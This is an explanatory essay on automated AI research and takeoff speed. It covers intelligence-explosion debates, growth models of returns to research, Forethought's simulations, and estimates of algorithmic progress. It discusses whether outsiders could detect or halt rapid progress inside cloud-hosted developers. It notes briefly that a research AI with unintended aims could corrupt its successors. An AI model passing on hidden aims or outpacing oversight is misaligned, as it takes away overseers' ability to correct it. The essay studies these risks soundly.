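# How fast AI progress could go, and whether it could be stopped, once AI research is automated inside cloud-hosted developers

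## What automated AI research is and why its speed matters

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. It ranges from a coding assistant fixing a bug in the software that trains a model to AI systems choosing the research questions, running the experiments and training their own successors while people look on. Developers already use AI a good deal for the simpler work, and some have announced full automation as a goal. OpenAI wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026).

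Automated AI research draws attention because it creates a feedback loop in which better AI does more AI research and so produces better AI. If the loop is strong, AI could improve much faster than it does today, on computers that outsiders cannot inspect. Anyone who wanted to slow or stop the process would have to notice it and then act while it was still going on.

### One turn of the research cycle

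Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if its training left out the easiest problems. Someone writes code to filter out those problems, trains one small model on the filtered set and an identical one on the full set, and analyzes the results to see whether any difference is real or noise. If the gain holds at several model sizes, the developer uses the filter in a full training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. The developer then evaluates the finished model for ability and danger and deploys it, often to its own staff before customers. Once that model writes the next filter, it is helping to develop its successor.

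Toner and colleagues divide AI research between two jobs. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and collect data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which projects get the chips. Their report draws on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. At that time AI helped most with the engineering. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes work that would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading developer had used internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, the practice worlds in which a model earns a score for doing well. Models also graded the output of other models on a massive scale. But the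 report also cites one study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

AI's share of the work has grown since then, by the developers' own figures, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) lists systems that run experiments to improve AI step by step. The work left to people is mainly deciding which questions deserve an expensive experiment, when to commit to a large training run, and whether to release the result. AI's progress at making these decisions is hard to track. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering up through experiments and ideas to strategy, and they knew of no benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) for ideas or strategy.

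### Where the work happens

A cloud-hosted developer is a company whose models, research agents and training runs are all in remote data centres. For example, a researcher in an office might type a request to try two hundred variants of the filter. Two hundred agents then start up in a building several hundred miles away. Each is a copy of the same trained model, with tools for writing and running code. Each writes its variant and submits it to the scheduler, the program that decides which job gets which chips and when. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set by training and define the model, are stored in the same building, and the chips that run the agents load copies of them. When a training run produces better weights, the developer replaces the file, and all two hundred agents are better researchers the next time they start. This whole process can happen without anything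 leaving the building.

Some developers own and operate the data centres they use. Others rent from a cloud provider, and a single company can do both. This matters for any attempt to halt AI progress, because a cloud provider has some control over the machines a developer rents from it, but not over those the developer owns.

### Takeoff and the events it covers

Takeoff is the usual name for the transition to very powerful AI. AI Impacts, a research group, describes it as a move from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". It also gives the scale that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Because influence on the world is hard to date, a narrower definition works better for research. It defines takeoff as the period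 in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and measures its speed by how long that takes.

Arguments about takeoff often conflate three events that might not happen together. Full automation means that AI systems do all the research work. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration that quickly makes AI far more capable than the most capable people.

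Full automation of AI research could fail to accelerate progress. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrated this in a September 2023 talk at the developer Anthropic. In his example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after three papers it has found a way to run on half the computing power. Two copies now fit on the same chips, but the next halving is harder and takes more papers. If it takes four, the two copies finish in two months and progress has sped up, which Davidson called "Foom". If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down even though no human does any of the work, which he called "Fizzle".

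Acceleration can also hit a ceiling after a few rounds, before it becomes an explosion. Or something other than intelligence may be accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the labour force explodes in growth models that track efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. A million copies of a competent researcher are not the same as one researcher far cleverer than any person, although the copies might well work out how to build such a researcher. Fast progress does not require full automation either. Toner and colleagues describe a future in which AI research moves very rapidly and people remain central to it, because each advance needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make.

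### What speed would change

Davidson's calculations explain why people take the faster outcomes seriously. The chips used to train a large model can run it afterwards. On his illustrative figures, they would run 40 million forward passes (single runs of input through the model) per second. Even if matching one second of human thought took a thousand passes, the chips would do the thinking of 40,000 people working nonstop, compared with the hundreds of people who were then advancing the state of the art at AI companies.

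Davidson saw a real possibility that software progress would then run ten times faster than it did in 2023. The research group Epoch AI had found that training methods were becoming about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Ten years of those gains in one year would make training about 10,000 times more efficient, which he compared to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 and something close to GPT-4. This progress would start from a system that could already do the work of the best researchers.

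Progress at that pace would be harder for people to supervise. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and leave less time to read them, while competition pushes every company to automate as fast as it can. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that capabilities would advance faster than safety research and deliberation inside the company. Bigger jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from moderately capable systems, and a lead of a few months over a rival would matter much more. A system with aims its makers did not intend could also corrupt every system after it if it were used for research.

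The workshop's participants disagreed about how soon automated AI research would affect the rest of the world. Some found it self-evident that an AI system good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected each new field to require its own data and slow trial and error, as in materials science or manufacturing. Such a delay could give governments time to respond.

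### The debate from Good to Davidson

The loop is an old idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good wanted such a machine built, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The passage on the explosion doesn't estimate how long it would take, and it assumes that enough intelligence is all a designer needs.

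The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the timescale in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", and by fast he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). He thought a system that improved itself would either stall or accelerate sharply, with little chance of settling at a pace people could follow. Hanson doubted that the increase would be local. He found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at nearly all mental work, but he saw intelligence as an accumulation of many separate skills and improvements, so he could not see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would out-innovate everyone else combined. That objection is weaker against a company with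 an enormous stock of chips than against the small project he had in mind.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that AI would cause upheaval before the most powerful systems exist, because cruder but capable versions would be easier to build and would already have large effects. He therefore expected a slow takeoff. His test for one, as recorded by AI Impacts, is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. The test is of limited use for detecting automated research, because a developer that kept its best agents to itself could speed up its research greatly without changing world output.

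Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI could improve without any single system rewriting itself. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, he described a base of AI technology that advances "at AI speed" as developers use each new technique in their research. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) called research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate". In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) located the improvement in distributed systems and held that people could guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop without slowing it. His account resembles the AI companies of 2026 much more closely than Yudkowsky's lone system does.

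By 2023 Davidson was analysing takeoff in terms of computing power. He asked how much of it is needed to train and run a model, how quickly better methods reduce that amount, and what happens when AI labour becomes abundant while the stock of chips stays the same. This compute-centric approach framed the dispute in quantities that researchers could try to measure. Davidson told his audience at Anthropic that he thought the answers were very uncertain.

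### Four premises

The worry about cloud-hosted developers rests on four premises:

1. AI systems can take over the whole of AI research, including the choice of what to study.
2. Once they have, the loop sustains itself.
3. Hosting and secrecy let the gains spread fast and unseen.
4. Detection, authority and the practical means of halting the process would arrive too late.

AI might not be able to take over research completely. The parts left to people would then limit the overall pace, as Amdahl's law in computer science describes for any process that is only partly sped up. AI might write all the code while people still had to devise the research programmes, or researchers might keep discovering new kinds of work that only they can do. If AI systems kept getting better at engineering for years without a similar improvement in choosing problems, that would be strong evidence against the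 idea that they can do the whole job.

A self-sustaining loop requires AI labour to grow faster than improvements get harder to find. Evidence that each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice the effort of the one before would count against such a loop. So would evidence that experiments limit the pace of progress. Davidson considered this the strongest objection, because a month-long experiment takes a month no matter how many AI researchers are waiting for it. He did not think it decisive, since some gains, such as better prompts or better tools around a finished model, need no large experiments. He also pointed out that a loop that eventually fizzles out could first produce a period of very rapid progress, which might be dangerous enough on its own.

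The argument for rapid spread is that software costs almost nothing to copy. But extra agents need spare chips, and an improvement that requires training from scratch has to wait for the training run. Davidson replies that a developer with a 10,000-fold gain could train for one month instead of three and still keep a third of the gain. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, predicts that automation will come gradually and almost entirely out of public view. It likens the public to a bystander who notices little difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. The secrecy claim would weaken if outsiders could infer the pace of research from things that are harder to hide, such as hiring, chip orders or the jump in ability between released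 models. It would also weaken if developers released their best models about as soon as they began to use them.

Whether a halt would come too late depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for legislation, but in a ten-week one the decision would rest with whoever at the company can cancel jobs in the scheduler. The best evidence that a halt could come in time would be a case in which a developer or a government noticed a change of pace early and stopped the work with time to spare. Toner and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the warning would be clear. At their workshop, those who expected fast progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence for the other view. When models used a mouse and keyboard badly, those expecting a plateau could see a limit on the models' intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could see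 a fault in the surrounding software that better tools would soon fix. If that pattern holds, a law that let regulators act only once experts agreed would take effect very late in a takeoff.

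## Growth models of AI systems that improve AI

If AI systems did AI research, the resulting feedback loop could speed up, run at a steady pace or die away. To work out which would happen, several groups have used an equation from economics that describes how research adds to technology. Their models assume that AI systems can do the research, but whether the loop would then sustain itself remains an open question.

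### From Jones's equation to a condition for acceleration

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research progress. With S for the efficiency of AI software and L for the quantity of research labour, it reads:

dS/dt = a × L^λ × S^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which S rises, and a is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers' efforts add up. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, but below 1 progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

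Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage rate of growth, which is proportional to L^λ × S^(−β). With a fixed staff, that rate falls as software improves. Technology has kept growing anyway because the population has grown with it. This was Jones's explanation, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

If AI systems replace the researchers, the amount of research labour is the stock of chips, C, multiplied by the work the software gets out of each chip, S, so L = C × S. With C fixed, the equation makes the percentage growth of S proportional to S^(λ−β).

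Each doubling of efficiency therefore enlarges the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides the pace by 2^β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and fades if r is below 1.

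Small differences in r can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes two months. At r = 1.2, the second doubling needs 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the first. The first doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the second takes 0.89 times as long, or about 1.8 months. At r = 0.7, the second doubling needs 2.69 times as much research, so even with twice the workforce it takes 1.35 times as long, or about 2.7 months. In each case, the time per doubling keeps changing by the same factor.

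| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 29 | 107 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, take a year at r = 1.2 and nearly nine years at r = 0.7. The same calculation applies to the paper-writing AI researcher in Davidson's 2023 talk. In his "Fizzle" scenario, the first gain took three papers and the next took eight, so r is about 0.7.

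Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is the best-known argument that r could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Eth and Davidson assumed that research labour would first jump to the equivalent of perhaps millions of top researchers. They guessed that software efficiency, which they thought was doubling about every six months, would then double every month or two. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that jump depends on r. Because the equation treats human and AI labour alike, researchers can estimate r in advance from the record of human research. Eth and Davidson judged that r was probably above 1, and concluded that AI could become dramatically more capable within months on a fixed stock of chips.

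They also put figures on Davidson's point that a loop can be fast for a while before it fades. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. That is very roughly what the best AI systems now gain in a year from software, hardware and extra spending combined. Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which seems very unlikely to happen by chance. But Forethought suggests that people could keep growth close to exponential by putting up barriers when progress was too fast and removing them when it was too slow, much as they did with COVID lockdowns.

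### Why the run to infinity is not a forecast

At r = 1.2, the doubling times in the toy example shrink by the same fraction every time, so even infinitely many of them add up to only 18.3 months. By month 18, the software would be more than ten billion times as efficient as at the start and doubling about once a day. At 18.3 months, its efficiency would be infinite.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes the predicted infinity would occur. A growth equation can fit the early part of a process well and then fail, as an exponential equation does when a population runs out of room. If an equation predicts an infinite value at some date, something it leaves out must limit growth by then.

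Jones's equation leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. The equation is continuous, so every tiny gain starts producing further gains as soon as it appears. In practice, a person or system has to train the better model, test it and deploy it. The paper calls the length of one round the generation time, and proves that a quantity growing in this way can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large.

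In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where the condition holds. Suppose AI researchers do the work of doubling computer speeds, and run on the faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. But someone would then have to design and manufacture a new generation of chips in a day, then in an hour, then in a second.

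With a lower limit on the generation time, the model no longer predicts infinite growth in a finite time, but the early period changes little. If each doubling in the toy example at r = 1.2 requires one trip round the loop, and each trip takes at least a month, the first ten doublings take 13.2 months instead of 12.6, and the next ten take ten months instead of four. Anyone who had to react during the first year would hardly notice the difference.

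The paper therefore predicts that any explosion would come in phases. Growth would start out exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as machines took over more of each improvement cycle, settle into a much faster exponential once the cycles couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. The paper adds that a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change.

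### Forethought's simulation of full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, put numbers into a fuller version of the model. The simulation starts on the day an AI company fully automates its research. The paper defines this as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check that it is safe or take legal advice, so the results describe what would happen if no one intervened.

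Three inputs drive the results:

- **The initial jump:** how much faster software progress becomes on the day of full automation. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research:** r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the ceiling:** how far software can improve before it reaches the limits of what any software could do. The range is 6 to 16 factors of ten, which the paper equates with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

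Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, each time with values drawn at random from these ranges. They report a chance of about 60 per cent that at least three years' worth of AI progress (the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT) would happen within one year, and about 20 per cent that ten years' worth would. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. A year's worth of progress means progress from all sources at the recent pace. They attribute half of that to software, so getting three years' worth from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

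They conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast unless the whole approach to AI changes.

These percentages depend partly on guesses. The paper estimated r by starting from a value of 1.4 measured for image recognition and adjusting it five times, partly by judgement. The adjustments raised it to about 4, then lowered it to 1.2. For the initial jump, the paper used rough calculations and a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of how much full automation would speed up AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. It estimated the distance to the ceiling from comparisons with human learning, such as how much better the brain might learn with thousands of years of data.

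Some of the paper's results do little more than restate its assumptions. It puts the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60 per cent, which is the share of the chosen range for r that lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale used for the draws. The main result depends heavily on the initial jump. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that rate for a year, the company would get eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, which already exceeds the three-year mark.

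Forethought concedes most of this. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, puts little faith in the specific numbers and includes a caveat headed "Garbage in, garbage out". The simulation is still useful for showing which assumptions to examine. One is the eightfold jump, which is a big claim whatever the value of r.

### Elasticities around the loop

The toy example includes the number of AI workers but not how good they are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats efficiency and capability as separate quantities. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In the paper's basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems find improvements faster, and those improvements add to the stock of algorithms.

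Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raised capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raised the rate of discovery by 0.3 per cent, the loop's strength would be 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The model then adds the direct effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, since past work can make new work easier or harder. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1. In the toy example, the direct effect is 1−β and the loop's strength is λ, so the condition is again λ > β.

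Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. For example, if the parts of research left to people delayed the rest, the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability would fall towards zero, and so would the product.

**Narrow and broad capabilities.** The loop only needs AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for an acceleration in narrow skills, such as optimising training code, without a matching gain in broad economic usefulness. They think this kind is more likely in the near term, because it is easy to check whether code runs faster or a proof is correct. Progress could then be very fast in software and mathematics but slow in messier work. The gap might close later if the narrow system discovered, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. In the meantime, economic statistics would be a poor way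 to detect a takeoff.

**Growth spurts.** AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would fall only by half. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. A surge can also end because little room for improvement remains. If low-level chip code already achieves 50 per cent of the hardware's maximum performance, it can at most double in speed. A few months of measured acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

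**Economic loops.** More capable AI also earns more money, which buys more chips and data. The larger version of the model adds together three loops: the core loop through algorithms, one where revenue pays for training chips and data, and one where revenue pays for the chips that run experiments and AI researchers. The total can exceed 1 even when the core loop alone does not. According to the paper, individual companies already reinvest revenue this way, although investors still supply most of the money. The paper leaves these economic loops out of its calibration, mainly for simplicity and because the larger ones are expected to be slower.

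### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the core loop is strong enough today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, which combines many benchmarks. Three numbers go into the calculation:

1. **Returns to research of about 1.** They take both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research to have been tripling each year.
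2. **About 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of efficiency.** This comes from Epoch's data on how scores rise with training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable.
3. **The extra research effort that comes with each ECI point.** They found almost no evidence on this, so they solved for the value that would sustain acceleration.

With returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. To keep progress from slowing, a gain of 4.5 points of capability therefore has to double research effort, which works out to roughly 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

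They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineering work more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and over the same period Anthropic's staff came to report that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, with everything else held fixed, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. The next doubling would take around a third longer, and the feedback loop would weaken.

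The authors call the calculation very rough. The true return may be well under 9 per cent, because they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's work with AI, which is only one of the inputs to research. The fourfold figure also comes from a document about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the authors expect the return to be rising, so the last few points may have been worth much more than the first few.

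The threshold is no more certain. The paper also lists an estimate by Epoch's Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, once everything that goes into a model is counted. If efficiency grew that fast while research inputs only tripled, returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are therefore growing much faster than the paper assumes, the same rate of progress implies lower returns and a higher threshold.

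So the calibration supports little more than "probably not yet". Even precise figures would leave some doubt. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an elasticity above 1 today doesn't prove that an explosion is under way, nor does one below 1 rule it out, because later progress depends on elasticities at capability levels nobody has reached. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on running AI for research, or by running a trial that gives only some researchers a better model.

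### Limits on experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. In Forethought's simulation, research output depends equally on labour and experimental compute, so doubling the labour with the same compute raises the research input by only 41 per cent. By the paper's simplest estimate, 900 times as much labour, from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, makes software progress about 15 times faster. The extra speed contributes a factor of 5.5 and the extra researchers a factor of only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel hinder one another.

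The same adjustments also reduce the acceleration. At the paper's median settings, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, compared with 89 per cent in the toy example, even though r is 1.2 in both. If the first doubling took two months, ten would take about 17 months instead of 12.6, ignoring any slowdown from a ceiling.

These figures assume that extra research labour can always partly make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. Labour and compute might instead be strong complements, like drivers and lorries, where a firm with ten lorries gains nothing from a thousandth driver. Progress would then jump when AI took over the research, but soon reach a limit set by the available chips. Attempts to measure which of these is closer to the truth have been inconclusive, so the mild slowdown from scarce compute in the simulation is an assumption.

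Forethought suggests that more efficient software could get around the limit on chips, because the same experiment would need fewer of them and a fixed stock could run more experiments. But the most informative experiments often need about as much compute as training the best current models, and those models keep getting bigger.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that some algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. If most progress were of that kind, a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding better algorithms but gain little from them until it had more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues add, however, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their supply of chips was growing rapidly. If it stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs.

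### Retraining and delay

If research gets twice as fast and training doesn't, finished ideas can't be used until the next training run. Forethought models Davidson's suggested remedy, in which a company uses part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses up one doubling of efficiency. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of efficiency, it now doubles after six.

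The results hardly change, with the chance of three years' progress in one year still just under 60 per cent and the chance of ten years' progress still just under 20 per cent. This version lets training time keep shrinking for as long as progress keeps accelerating, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that it will reach a minimum. Different feedback loops would have different minimum times. An agent can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, while a better training method takes months to produce gains and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

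Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences studies the delay directly in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), using an idea from epidemiology. A disease spreads when each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, AI progress in his model amplifies itself when each gain in research ability leads, through the next generation of systems, to a larger gain. His reproduction number is the strength of this feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the toy example, it equals r.

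Delay limits how fast the amplification can go, but doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months between an improvement and its use in research, a gain takes at least ten months to double through the loop, no matter how much research the company does in the meantime. A company whose reproduction number had passed 1 might therefore look for some time like one merely making good progress.

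In Burtsev's model, more money, staff or chips can make progress very fast even while the reproduction number stays below 1, so rapid benchmark gains are poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A better test would be to compare successive generations of AI to check whether each gain in research ability does more than the last to produce the next one, but this requires data from inside the companies.

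In his model, several organisations can each have a reproduction number below 1 and still form a self-amplifying system if they learn enough from one another. In one scenario, an open group of developers goes from a lower capability mark to a higher one in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories that share little take 6.1 years, even though the open group puts in less effort. The numbers are illustrative, but the scenarios suggest that a developer's secrecy may slow the field as a whole even while it hides that developer's progress.

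### Ceilings

Software can't improve forever, because hardware limits what any program can do. Forethought's model lowers r by the same amount at every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings, so progress accelerates for a while and then slows down for most of the remaining distance. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r could easily decline much faster, or could hold steady until software is close to the limit.

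The ceiling might also be lower than the limits of software in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible causes, including the limits of neural networks and of silicon chips, and a lack of training data for skills that people seldom write down. In Burtsev's model, a new kind of architecture can raise the ceiling and restart the amplification, so progress might come in bursts with slower stretches between them.

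A burst can also end before anyone recognises it. In the weaker of Burtsev's self-amplifying scenarios, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches the lower capability mark, which he intends as roughly human-level ability. AI still reaches that mark in about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback.

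## What past progress shows about returns to research

To estimate r, the returns to research, from past human research, economists need the growth rates of research effort and algorithmic efficiency. Effort has roughly tripled each year at the leading companies. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, which is wide enough to support almost any view of takeoff.

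### How researchers measure efficiency

One training method is twice as efficient as another if it gets the same performance from half the compute. The simplest way to track efficiency is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and see how quickly the least training compute among them fell over time. There are rarely more than a handful of suitable models, and the results can be absurd. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the training compute. As an annual rate, that would be a 244-million-fold gain in efficiency.

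*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted one formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The formula starts from a scaling law, which predicts how well a model guesses the next word from its size and the amount of text it trained on. It then lets each unit of size and text count for more each year, at the rate that best fits the data. By this estimate, the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of a little under three each year, which later work usually rounds to three.

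The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, which turns that model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. It also includes only reductions in the computing needed for things AI could already do. As Forethought points out, ChatGPT was GPT-3.5 with extra training in conversation and a good interface, and nobody knows how much more computing it would have taken to get the same improvement without them.

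Other kinds of software have improved at very different speeds. Forethought's survey gives efficiency doubling times of about 15 months for image recognition, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. Among algorithms in general, close to half of the families studied barely improved over several decades, even on very large problems. If AI research moved to a new kind of system, its past rate of progress might be a poor guide to its future rate.

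### Why the estimates disagree

Some estimates made since 2024 are close to the original one. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 3.5 times a year for all of training, taken from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). Epoch AI lists the same paper's estimate as 3 times a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 40. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

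Ho now favours a much higher figure than the one in his 2024 paper. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, though he holds it loosely. The new figure includes post-training, where progress has been fast. By one estimate he cites, the step to early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

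*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds even faster progress, with the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year among models from 2023 to 2025. But matching an existing model is easier than surpassing the best one, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability using 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation requires the larger model to exist already, so it helps much less when a developer is trying to surpass its own best system, as the core feedback loop requires.

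At the other extreme, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds efficiency gains of only about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay the same. Better data may therefore explain part of the gap. Ho gives this explanation considerable weight, since developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text and now spend billions on data. This complicates estimates of r, because counting only a company's staff and chips as research effort overstates its researchers' productivity if the company bought its efficiency gains from data suppliers.

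The statistical model assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, but the companies with the most chips may also have the best methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Gains that depend on scale

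The average rate also doesn't show where the gains come from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 estimate implies for the decade to 2023. They removed refinements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most refinements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for changes they couldn't test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

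They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from two changes: the transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which corrected how developers divided computing between bigger models and more data. Cunningham and colleagues cite slightly different figures from this research, 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and 1.5 at small scale.

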